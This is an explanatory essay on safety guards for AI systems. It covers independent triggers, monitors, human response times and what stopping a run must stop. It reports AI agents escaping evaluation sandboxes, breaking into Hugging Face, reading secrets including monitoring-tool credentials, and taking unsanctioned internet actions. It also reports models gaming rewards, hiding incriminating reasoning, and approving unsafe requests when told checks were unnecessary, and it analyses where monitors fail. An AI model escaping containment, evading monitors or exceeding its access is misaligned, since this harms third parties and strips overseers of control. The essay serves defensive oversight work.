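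Testing can support an estimate of *p*A. About 3,000 realistic demands without a failure give 95% confidence that *p*A is below 0.001, and Littlewood and Rushby consider figures down to about 0.0001 feasible. Testing cannot prove that B has no faults, because the next demand might always reveal one.

The case for B has to come mainly from its simplicity. Engineers can write a precise specification of the few things B must do, prove mathematically that the design meets it, and have other people check both. Tests without a failure add some support. Littlewood and Rushby think these methods could justify a *p*B between 0.01 and 0.0001, and they use the most cautious value, 0.01, in their example.

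They also set a strict rule for the final assessment. If it reveals a single failure or fault in B, the claim of perfection fails and the owner must replace the whole channel. The rule is sensible because repairing one fault after another mostly shows that mistakes were easy to make, which undermines a later claim of perfection.

The figure is still a judgement. A *p*B of 0.01 means roughly that if a hundred teams developed such a channel in the same way, one of the channels would contain a dangerous fault. Nobody has run that trial, and Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that there is no experience in assessing probabilities of this kind. Their approach is still clearly better than guessing a covariance, because reviewers can read an entire small channel and argue about specific steps in its proof, but have no comparable way to inspect how the difficulties of two large programs overlap.

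*Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) develops a method, also described by Littlewood and Rushby, that avoids the allowance for linked doubts. An assessor multiplies the two claimed limits and adds the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% confident that *p*A is below 0.0001, and 90% confident that *p*B is below 0.0001, can be 85% confident that the pair fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. The remaining 15% is a serious weakness, because the method gives no limit on how often the pair might fail if either claim is wrong.

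### When the requirements are wrong

The simple channel does not protect against a mistake about what it should do. Leveson and Turner say that most accidents involving computers come from errors in the requirements, such as an overlooked situation, and they regard the Therac-25 as unusual because coding errors were involved. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, which also recommends guards for AI, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report the same pattern in modern aircraft accidents. They attribute these accidents to faults in the safety requirements, and none to a failure to check that the software met them. The designers of the 737 MAX, for example, had not dealt with the danger of one faulty sensor.

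An Airbus A340 had a similar problem on 8 February 2005, on a flight from Hong Kong to London. Littlewood and Rushby describe how two engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the transfer of fuel between tanks, and the aircraft relied on whichever appeared healthier. The one it chose could not send commands to the pumps. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam.

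The aircraft also had a separate device that measured the fuel and produced its own low-level warning. But the computer that displayed warnings suppressed this one unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers had more data. This logic made the independent sensor useless when the crew needed it. A proof that the warning computer met its specification would not have helped, because the specification required it to suppress the warning. The investigators recommended changing the logic so that the separate device could always raise the alarm.

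## What can act as an independent trigger for an AI system?

Many possible triggers for an AI system are no more independent than the Airbus's separate fuel sensor, which could not raise an alarm on its own. They may use text that the model wrote, rely on the same misleading data, or run on a closely related model. A trigger's independence from the model therefore matters as much as its accuracy.

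### The guarded architecture

A guard is a checker that runs outside an AI component and can block or override the component's actions. The designer treats the component as untrusted and asks only whether the guard would stop a dangerous action.

In the simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, the guard switches between two controllers. The complex one normally runs the system because it performs better. The guard lets a command through only if the simple controller could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over as the fallback. Safety depends on the guard and the fallback, which can both be small enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

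Suppose an AI model flies a drone that must stay inside a fixed area, and the drone is heading for the boundary at 20 metres a second. The guard takes half a second to react, during which the drone covers 10 metres. The fallback then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which stops the drone in another 50 metres. With 5 metres added for errors in the measured position, the switch to the fallback has to start 65 metres from the boundary. At 10 metres a second, it could start 22.5 metres away.

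This calculation does not depend on how the AI chooses its route, so the owner can install a new model without redoing the calculation, as long as the drone itself stays the same.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, set out a fuller template for systems that use machine learning. It includes recovery actions and separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. On the drone, these guards might check the wind, the motors and the flight path.

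The fallback is harder to design when stopping is dangerous. A survey of AI in robots and vehicles, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), gives the examples of a robot balancing or bearing a load. Such a robot needs a planned sequence of movements, and a complicated fallback is more likely to contain faults of its own.

### The case for relying on guards

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish two ways to justify confidence in a system that contains AI. Under the dependability perspective, engineers place little or no trust in the AI component and base their confidence on guards. Under the trustworthiness perspective, they trust the component itself because of careful training, internal guardrails and automated examination. Designs can fall anywhere between the two. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance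 Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this a choice between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI", and urge engineers to aim for safe use.

Their argument starts from critical systems that may typically fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate that low, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody has that understanding of a large neural network, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from a design that people can read. Safety must therefore depend on other parts of the system, which engineers do understand.

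Bloomfield and Rushby support this with an example from Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University. In the example, one system has 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million demands, and another has 100,000, each of which appears once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, the first system's developers will have seen nearly all of its faults and can fix them, but the second system's developers will have seen about 1% of theirs, and fixing those will barely change the failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby expect AI systems to resemble the second case. A guard that checks the outcome can still help, because it doesn't have to identify which fault caused the danger.

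This is a good argument against relying on the AI component alone, but improving the component may still be worthwhile, even though Bloomfield and Rushby call the alignment of opaque AI systems "an intractable problem". Suppose a guard misses 1% of dangerous actions. If better training reduces those actions from 1 in 100 tasks to 1 in 1,000, harm falls from 1 task in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, as long as the remaining dangerous actions are no harder for the guard to catch. Nobody can prove in advance that the training will achieve this, but operators can measure how often the guard steps in.

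The argument also assumes that a good guard exists. Such a guard needs an accurate picture of the world and a definition of harm that it can check.

### What a guard has to know

If the drone's position reading is wrong by 80 metres, the guard may let it fly 15 metres past the boundary before the fallback takes over. Conventional navigation equipment can keep such errors small, and engineers can assess how often it fails. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system "assuredly guarded", because neither the guard's model of the world nor its response depends on AI. If the guard is simple enough to be plausibly free of dangerous faults, like the simple channel in Littlewood and Rushby's model, the owner can make very strong claims about the whole system.

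A self-driving car is much harder to guard. To check whether a manoeuvre is safe, a guard needs the positions of other cars and pedestrians, and recognising them usually takes AI. Some proposed guards check the car's planned movements against the same list of objects that the main system uses, so they miss any pedestrian that the main system has missed.

A conventional emergency brake avoids this problem but covers fewer dangers. In American Automobile Association tests cited by Bloomfield and Rushby, automatic braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against side-on collisions at intersections. A brake that reacts to every unidentified object will also stop the car needlessly. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a layer in between, modelled on nuclear plants, where a limitation system often corrects a problem before the emergency shutdown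 has to act. If the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the middle layer could change lanes as a precaution, so the car would not need the emergency brake.

Extra sensors help only if the system combines their readings well. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. The car had cameras, radar and laser sensors, and it first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other object, so it never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a particularly poor way to combine sensors. Better methods are now in use, but they say nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either.

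Defining harm is a greater obstacle for general-purpose models. A rule that a drone must stay inside a given area is easy to check, but a rule that a model must not help anyone cheat is not. A request to rewrite an essay may come from a student who is plagiarising or from someone who wants to improve their English. The text can be identical in both cases, so a more accurate reading of it would not show which person sent it.

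Guardrails inside a language model rely on the model's own interpretation of what is happening, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it is hard to call them independent or diverse. External guards are better, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect only weak assurance from them, because these guards will often need AI too. Guards that enforce narrow, clearly defined limits will therefore be the strongest.

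### A power-grid experiment

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, November 2026), a preprint, measures what happens when a guard relies on the same data as the AI it checks. It simulates a local electricity network, or feeder, with 26 solar installations. Solar power raises the voltage on the feeder, so the operator limits how much each installation may export. An AI agent or another program requests higher limits, and a gate approves or refuses each request. A request is unsafe if it would push the voltage anywhere on the feeder more than 5% above nominal.

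Xia tested the gates on 1,654 requests chosen to be difficult. The safe requests would have left the highest voltage 0.05 to 1 percentage point below the limit, and the unsafe ones would have put it 0.05 to 1.5 percentage points above. The gates could not see the feeder's true state, which the simulation used only to score their decisions.

The ordinary gate uses the same data as the agent. It estimates the feeder's present state from sensor readings, reports from the solar installations and demand forecasts, then uses a computer model to predict the effect of the request. It also runs two standard tests for bad data.

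The independent gate does all this and adds two checks. It reads four customer electricity meters at places where the request is expected to raise the voltage most. It adds the predicted rise to each reading and refuses the request if any total is over the limit. It then tries a quarter or half of the change and compares the effect with the prediction. If a check fails, the gate refers the request to a human operator.

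With accurate data, the ordinary gate approved only 3% of unsafe requests and refused only 3% of safe ones. Xia then corrupted the data that the agent and the ordinary gate share. The table shows how several gates handled the 147 unsafe requests in that test, and how many safe requests each gate refused when the data were accurate.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, corrupted data | Safe requests refused, accurate data |
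|---|---|---|
| Shared data | 95% | 3% |
| Shared data, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Shared data, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Shared source read a second time and compared with the estimate | 94% | 3% |
| Separate meters, compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Separate meters, used to re-check the request | 3.2% | 21% |
| The same, plus the small trial | 3.1% | 22% |

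With accurate data, the ordinary gate would have refused 99% of the same unsafe requests. An owner who tested it only under normal conditions would have had no warning that corrupted data could make it almost useless. Stricter limits did not solve the problem, because a margin wide enough to stop most unsafe requests also stopped every safe one.

The independent gate refused 22% of safe requests, which is a real drawback, but the rate would probably be lower in everyday use. Without the small trial, the gate refused 56% of safe requests that came within a quarter of a percent of the limit, but only 1% of those that stayed more than three-quarters of a percent below it. An operator could use the extra checks only for requests near the limit.

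### Why the same meters gave different results

The owner of the ordinary gate could add the four meter readings to its estimate instead of building a separate check. Xia compared the two approaches, with both gates set to refuse about the same share of safe requests. The gate approved 32% of unsafe requests when the readings were added to the shared estimate, and 8% when they were used to re-check each request.

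Suppose the voltage at one house is 4% above nominal, corrupted data have pulled the estimate down to 2%, and the request would add 2 points. The true result would be 6%, which is over the 5% limit. The three methods would treat the request as follows:

- The ordinary gate adds 2 to its estimate of 2, predicts 4% and approves the request.
- A gate that adds the meters to the estimate corrects only part of the error. In Xia's tests, the four readings typically removed 16% of it, which here would raise the estimate from 2% to about 2.3%. The gate predicts 4.3% and approves.
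- A gate that re-checks the request starts from the meter's 4%, predicts 6% and refuses.

The computer calculates the estimate from all the data, weighting each reading by its expected accuracy. False readings that appear as reliable as the true ones can therefore offset them. The direct check does not weigh the readings against each other, so any one of the four meters can block the request.

Comparing the meter readings with the estimate also worked poorly, because small differences could be ordinary meter error. Even a small difference may be enough to hide an unsafe voltage. The direct check tests only whether the voltage would be unsafe.

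Blending the readings worked better when Xia set the estimating gate to give much less weight to all data from the suspect source. The gate then approved about 10% of unsafe requests, which is not clearly different from the direct check's 8%. It also did better than the direct check when only a small part of the data was false. But this setting requires the owner to know in advance which source to distrust. The direct check is also easier to audit, because it consists of one addition and one comparison for each meter.

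Xia then designed attacks for each gate and ran them on new requests. The gate that blended in the meter readings approved 78% of the unsafe requests, and the independent gate approved 20%. Most of the unsafe requests that the independent gate approved would have exceeded the limit only slightly. Among requests that would have exceeded it by more than half a percent, the independent gate approved 1.7%, compared with 43% for the other gate.

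Those figures are for a corrected design. In the original, the independent gate still based its prediction partly on the shared data, and attacks adapted to it got 87% of unsafe requests approved. Xia changed the prediction to start from limits the operator had set itself. A designer who checks only where the sensor gets its reading can easily overlook such a shared input.

### How far the result applies

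The meters were not independent of errors in the operator's records. The feeder has three phases, which carry current separately, and the records list the phase for each solar installation and each meter. When those records were wrong, with no attacker involved, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the independent gate approved 12%. The small trial had added almost nothing against corrupted data, but here the independent gate approved 28% of unsafe requests without it.

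Xia also had three of Anthropic's Claude models handle requests themselves. They usually read the meters without being forced to, and when the shared data were corrupted, none of their decisions caused a violation. But when a request came with a note saying verification was unnecessary, two of the three models approved some unsafe requests. A gate outside the agents blocked all of these.

In another test, Xia offered two of the models the independent gate as an optional tool. They used it in at least 93% of cases, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Almost all the remaining violations came from the gate's own errors. Making a check compulsory therefore protects against an agent that skips it, but doesn't make the check more accurate.

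The experiment's only author also designed the gates, and no peer-reviewed version appears to exist. It covers one simulated feeder at single moments, with models from one developer. The 3.1% figure comes from only 147 unsafe requests, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3% to 7.3%. Real meters can also take minutes to return a reading. The exact percentages are unlikely to hold on a real network, but the large gap between shared and separate data, which persisted under adapted attacks, is good evidence that a guard should have its own source of information.

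### Comparing candidate triggers

AI developers seldom have a trigger as convenient as an electricity meter. The table lists alternatives and what each one shares with the model it guards.

| Candidate trigger | What it shares with the model | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The model writes it | Understanding why the model took an action |
| Internal activations | The model's whole computation, including its mistakes | Fast, continuous screening |
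| A second model | Often the developer, training data and inputs | Judging actions that no simple rule covers |
| Tool and network logs | Little, if the model cannot alter them | Establishing what the model did |
| Hardware-level isolation | Very little, if separate equipment enforces it | Blocking actions that are never allowed |
| Physical or financial records | Very little, if someone else keeps them | Checking claims about the outside world |

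**Written reasoning** is the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. It can reveal a plan before any harm occurs, which no record of completed actions can do. But it is the least independent trigger in the table, because if the model has misunderstood its instructions, its reasoning may contain the same misunderstanding and still look sensible.

A model's written reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's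 Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that part of Astra's reasoning is not in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accused the publication that broke the story of causing undue alarm. Even so, a safety case that relies on written reasoning would need to be checked again for every new model.

**Internal activations** are the numbers a model computes as it works. OpenAI runs classifiers on them for every token (a fragment of text) the model produces. When a classifier flags something suspicious, the case goes to slower automated investigators. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also uses such classifiers to detect cyber abuse in a model it has released to customers.

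This method is somewhat more independent than reading the model's reasoning, because it does not rely on what the model writes. But the classifier still depends on how the model represents the situation. If a false document leads the model to treat deleting a database as permitted, its activations may look much like those of a model that really has permission. The classifier may also lose accuracy when the developer retrains the model, much as a gauge may need recalibrating after someone modifies the tank.

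**A second model** can judge actions that are too varied for a fixed rule. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a separate classifier checks each action before it takes effect. It applies a quick yes-or-no filter, then reasons more carefully about any action the filter flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own messages, so the agent can't use them to influence its decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Anthropic has turned this check on by default for most subscription plans.

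Removing the agent's messages is a sensible step towards independence, but the two models still come from the same developer and read the same instructions. Even models from different developers can share weaknesses, as in the programming experiment by Ron and colleagues.

A checking model can miss many more harmful actions when it reads the same misleading text as the agent. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent attempts a harmful action in 1 task out of 1,000 and the checker misses 5% of such actions in tests. If the tests are representative, a harmful action gets through in 1 task out of 20,000. But if half of the harmful actions come from misleading text that both models read, and the checker misses 80% of those and 5% of the rest, it misses 42.5% overall. A harmful action then gets through in about 1 task out of 2,400.

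Developers can use several different checkers, but the most capable model may also be the most similar to the agent. In the online discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a commenter who appears to work at OpenAI favours the company's strongest models as the main monitors. The commenter says OpenAI checks each agent's activity several times with different monitors, including older models. That is a reasonable compromise, although older models from the same company may share much of their training data with newer ones.

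**Tool and network logs** record what the model did, such as the commands it ran and the addresses it contacted. A flow meter on the pipeline at Buncefield would have played a similar role, showing that petrol was still arriving whatever the tank gauge read. A separate system must make the record, because a log that the agent writes about its own work is just more text from the model. The model must also have no way to change the record.

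OpenAI says its automated investigators examine tool actions as well as reasoning, and that it is improving how it collects and monitors security logs. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. For Astra, OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to all customer use that involves tools. But an AI model that interprets the logs can still make the same mistakes as the agent. A fixed rule that raises an alarm whenever a program contacts a forbidden address is much cruder but much more independent.

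**Hardware-level isolation** limits what a model can reach. A computer with no network connection can't send data to the internet, whatever its software does. Isolation is mainly a barrier, but it can also act as a trigger if every blocked attempt raises an alarm or stops the run. Like the high-level switch on the tank, this trigger responds to a fixed limit and doesn't depend on an assessment of the model's intentions.

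OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for work that runs code written by its models, and has designed its network controls so that a single breach should not open a route to the internet. It describes these protections as sandboxes and network controls but does not say how much is in hardware. This matters because software barriers can have flaws that a capable model might find. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. That could strengthen the barriers, but would make them less independent if the defending model has the same blind spots as the model it guards against.

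**Physical and financial records** are the closest equivalent to Xia's meters. A warehouse can weigh a delivery that an agent says has arrived, and a company can compare an invoice with its own purchase order before an agent pays it. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested AI monitors for payment approvals and found that counting independent sources blocked fewer correct payments than counting votes, at equal safety. But much of what AI agents do has no outside record to compare it with. For example, there is no such record of whether code is well designed or a summary is fair.

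The best trigger therefore depends on the harm. If an agent must never reach the internet, network equipment outside its control can enforce the limit and trip the run, and a second model adds little. If an agent might misuse its legitimate access, a simple rule may not detect the misuse, so the developer has to rely partly on model-based monitors. Those monitors can still reduce how often the simple barriers have to act, as the limitation system does in a nuclear plant. But three monitors that read the same messages and come from the same family of models should not count as three independent layers.

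## How quickly do AI developers require people to respond?

Detecting a breach is useful only if someone or something then stops the activity. At OpenAI, staff who receive the most serious alerts have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. At Anthropic, a classifier stops some activities before it alerts anyone. After the decisive alert in two incidents in July 2026, one at OpenAI and one at a British government institute, people took from one hour to more than five hours to stop the runs.

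### OpenAI's two limits

OpenAI's procedure, announced on 18 August 2026, has two time limits. Under the first, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system first detects the activity.

Under the second limit, staff paged about a likely violation of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. If both steps take the full time, the activity continues for an hour after the monitoring system detects it.

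The real delay can be longer, because neither limit covers the time before the system detects a problem or the time needed to carry out the pause. ONR's clock for reactor operators also starts only when the plant alerts them.

The second limit is also weaker than some press accounts suggest. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a run stops if staff cannot clear the flag in time. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the procedure calls for the teams to pause the run immediately. In its own wording, OpenAI describes what it expects of its staff but mentions no mechanism that would stop the run if they fail to act.

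A technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August repeats both limits. It adds that the most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and that those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds "within a short period of time". This would address the most obvious problem, that nobody responds, much as the 15-second acknowledgement does for fire alarms. But OpenAI does not say how long that period is or when the work will be finished, and it mentions only evaluations, not training runs. Someone could also answer the page but leave the activity running without reaching a decision. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed its limits after further incidents in September.

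OpenAI gives no reason for choosing 30 minutes in either case. The first figure may come from an older system. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that an earlier monitor for OpenAI's coding agents rated each interaction within 30 minutes after it ended. If an agent misbehaved in the first hour of a ten-hour session, the rating could arrive more than nine hours later, so counting from the first sign of trouble is a clear improvement.

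OpenAI requires the new monitoring for evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) if the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the monitoring covers all tool use. OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and did not monitor every run that used tools.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing a job needs, so a job that uses 1,000 chips would need about 200 more. According to The Next Web, OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and has not said what share of its total computing it now monitors.

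### Limits at other developers

For its riskiest tests, Anthropic chose a safety trigger that acts without waiting for a person. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that it built afterwards to detect a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and then alerts a person.

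Anthropic sets no time limit for that person to respond, and it hardly needs one, because the task has already ended and the review can wait. It has also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to have their monitors end the exercise first, then flag the violation to a person.

For most other internal work by agents, Anthropic relies on offline monitoring, which examines activity afterwards, with additional checks on the most autonomous agents. A time limit for people to respond would matter much more here, but Anthropic's post does not give one.

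*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a passage from Google DeepMind's published plan in which governance bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, review and approve a response plan when "alert thresholds are reached". The passage sets no deadline. This is a reasonable way to decide how to handle a new model, but it would be far too slow to stop an agent that is already breaking into another system. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI sets a time limit for staff who receive an urgent alert.

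### What can happen in an hour

OpenAI's 30-minute limit differs from the 30-minute rule for reactors because the activity may continue while people decide whether to stop it. At a reactor, the protection system acts first, and the plant must stay safe for about 30 minutes without help from its operators.

OpenAI's isolation and network controls stay in place during that time, so some protection remains. But the most serious alerts are for a likely violation of a critical boundary, so one of those controls may already have failed.

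The table shows how many actions agents could take during different delays. It uses an invented rate of one action every five seconds, with every agent working continuously.

| Delay before the pause | One agent | 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 | 2,400 |
| 1 minute | 12 | 14,400 |
| 30 minutes | 360 | 432,000 |
| 1 hour | 720 | 864,000 |

Most of these actions, such as reading a file or running a test, would probably be harmless. The table's figures are based on all 1,200 agents continuing to act, so they show the exposure when a problem affects the whole group, not when one agent misbehaves.

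Records from a real attack suggest a slower pace. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates the company's own reconstruction to 27 July. A passage that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* gives a total of about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds, or 163 an hour, across all the agents. The true total may be higher, because Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover.

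At that average pace, an hour's delay would let through less than 1% of the recorded attack, but a few actions can do most of the damage. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, the agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, they had posted working credentials where other agents could find them. Even if staff had been paged at 04:38, they could have met the 30-minute limit and still been too late to stop the credentials from spreading.

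OpenAI says in its public account of the incident that safeguards need to "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Its classifiers may be that fast, but a pause that waits for a human decision is not.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI's technical report describes warning signs well before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

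Agents in the test environment remained active until an internal software server failed late on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the server, and they took it offline, eight days after the first alert. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

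The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

OpenAI's security tool raised the decisive alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and had blocked all new ExploitGym runs by the end of that day.

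The agents did further damage between the alert and the first stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI's timeline places this at 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. A slow response can therefore also weaken the trigger, because agents with those credentials might be able to interfere with later alarms.

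If the August procedure had applied and staff had followed it, they would have begun the pause by about 12:33, before the agents read the secrets. However, the 19 July alert came from a different monitoring tool and reported unusual account activity. It might not have counted as a likely violation of a critical boundary, in which case the 30-minute limit would not have applied.

Independent evidence on these response times is limited. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. It also commissioned a separate analysis from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says their review covered only 7 to 13 July. The times for 19 July therefore come mainly from OpenAI's own account.

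OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If so, staff could have used their full 30 minutes and still had over 23 hours to prevent the breach. But the page would have helped only if staff then stopped the run, and on 27 June they investigated an alert and let the run continue.

The burden of proof in the August procedure may therefore matter more than its time limit. In June, the responders attributed the alert to a cyber evaluation, and the run continued. Under the new rule, that explanation would not be enough to clear an alert about a critical boundary, because an agent can break out of its environment during an authorised test. Staff would have to establish that no violation had occurred.

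### The AISI runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations.

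On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the testing systems. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found a harmful action on a public website. The team then stopped all related evaluations, including those that had not raised an alarm, and disabled internal access to the most capable models. AISI says it ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert.

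OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 unsanctioned actions, also says that AISI contained the activity within roughly an hour. OpenAI is probably repeating AISI's own figure, so its statement adds little confirmation. AISI intends to work with METR on an independent review.

The table compares the two incidents. For OpenAI, it starts with the internet access on 8 July, after the server was back in use.

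| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised activity began | 8 July, 00:06 UTC | 25 July |
| Alert that led to the stop | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Morning of 28 July |
| Time before that alert | About 11.5 days | About 2 to 3.5 days |
| Time from alert to stop | 5 hours 34 minutes, until the first runs began to stop | Under 1 hour, until all runs had ended |

AISI responded much faster, perhaps because its evaluation was smaller and the first review quickly found clear evidence of harm. But in both incidents the response accounted for about 2% or less of the time between the first unauthorised activity and the stop, so even an instant response would have barely shortened the exposure. AISI acknowledges that it detected the traffic through general monitoring after the fact, and it is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run.

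Anthropic took even longer to detect a problem. According to a follow-up letter from the office of US Representative Casar, Anthropic said that nobody noticed its first incident, in April 2026, for about three months. The company started checking its evaluation records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. A limit on human response time does not help during such a delay, because nobody has received an alert.

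### The case for waiting

The main argument for letting an activity continue during the check is that most alerts may be false. This is especially likely in cyber evaluations, where the developer has told the model to attack something, because an authorised attack on a test machine can look much like an unauthorised attack on a real one.

If the system pauses before staff check an alarm, each false alarm interrupts work. Suppose a training run has two false alarms a day and staff take 30 minutes to clear each one. The run would then lose an hour a day, or about 4% of its time. With 20 false alarms a day, it would lose ten hours, and the developer would be under pressure to weaken the monitor or switch it off. OpenAI has not published its false alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to its own.

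Frequent automatic stops can also teach a model to avoid detection if it earns less reward whenever the monitor catches it. Anthropic says it modified the classifier for its training environments to avoid this incentive. Industrial trips do not carry this risk, because the equipment they shut down does not learn from them. The risk is a good reason to design automatic stops carefully, but it does not justify leaving a suspected breach running, since a developer can keep data from the interrupted task out of training.

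### The case for pausing first

Pausing an evaluation or training run usually leaves it in a safe state. The developer loses time, but nobody outside the company depends on the run finishing that day. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so they can resume from an earlier point. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model, as much time as 144 half-hour pauses, after it saw signs that the model was gaming its rewards.

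Real incidents can cause even longer delays. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face attack. Two weeks is 672 half-hours, so on lost time alone, pausing first would break even if it prevented one such interruption for every 672 false alarms. This comparison overstates the benefit of pausing first, because the agents' activity went on for days and stopping it half an hour sooner might not have prevented the long pause. It also leaves out the harm to Hugging Face, which is the stronger reason to stop early.

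People who check alarms can also dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The warnings concerned training quality rather than urgent security threats, but the reviewers faced the same choice between stopping work and deciding that the monitor was wrong. Pausing the agent first does not prevent such mistakes, but it removes the pressure to decide quickly because the agent can't act during the check.

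The cost model for fire alarms leads to the same conclusion. A long wait is worthwhile only if harm builds up slowly, but a suspected breach of a critical boundary can do serious damage within minutes. Waiting is easier to defend for lesser alerts, such as signs that a model is cheating on a task with no connection to outside systems. Staff can investigate these alerts while the run continues, because the worst likely result is wasted training.

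Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, argues that no single response time suits every use. Where events move faster than people can act, it recommends limits that people set in advance and that the AI cannot bypass. For OpenAI's most serious alerts, that would mean cutting off the agents' tools and network access at once, then giving staff 30 minutes or longer to decide whether to restore them. OpenAI already has a monitor that can pause a long-running session before the user reviews the alarm. It is harder to ensure that the pause reaches every process the agents have started.

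## What does stopping an AI system have to stop?

Ending a model's process prevents it from producing anything new, but doesn't recall a payment the model has already ordered or halt a second agent that is doing part of the work. A trip for an AI system must also handle these, so its designer has to decide in advance what state it should leave everything in.

### The missing safe state

A trip moves a process to its safe state, so a designer who can't describe that state can't design or test the trip. The petrol tank's safe state is easy to describe because the tank can sit with its inlet valve closed.

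Software often has no such resting point. Suppose a program is moving customer records from one database to another, and someone stops it halfway. Each database now holds half the customers, and any service that needs the full list fails. The safe options would be to finish the move or undo it. Within one database, engineers can group changes so that either all of them happen or none do, but that protection rarely covers changes that span a bank, an email server and another company's agent.

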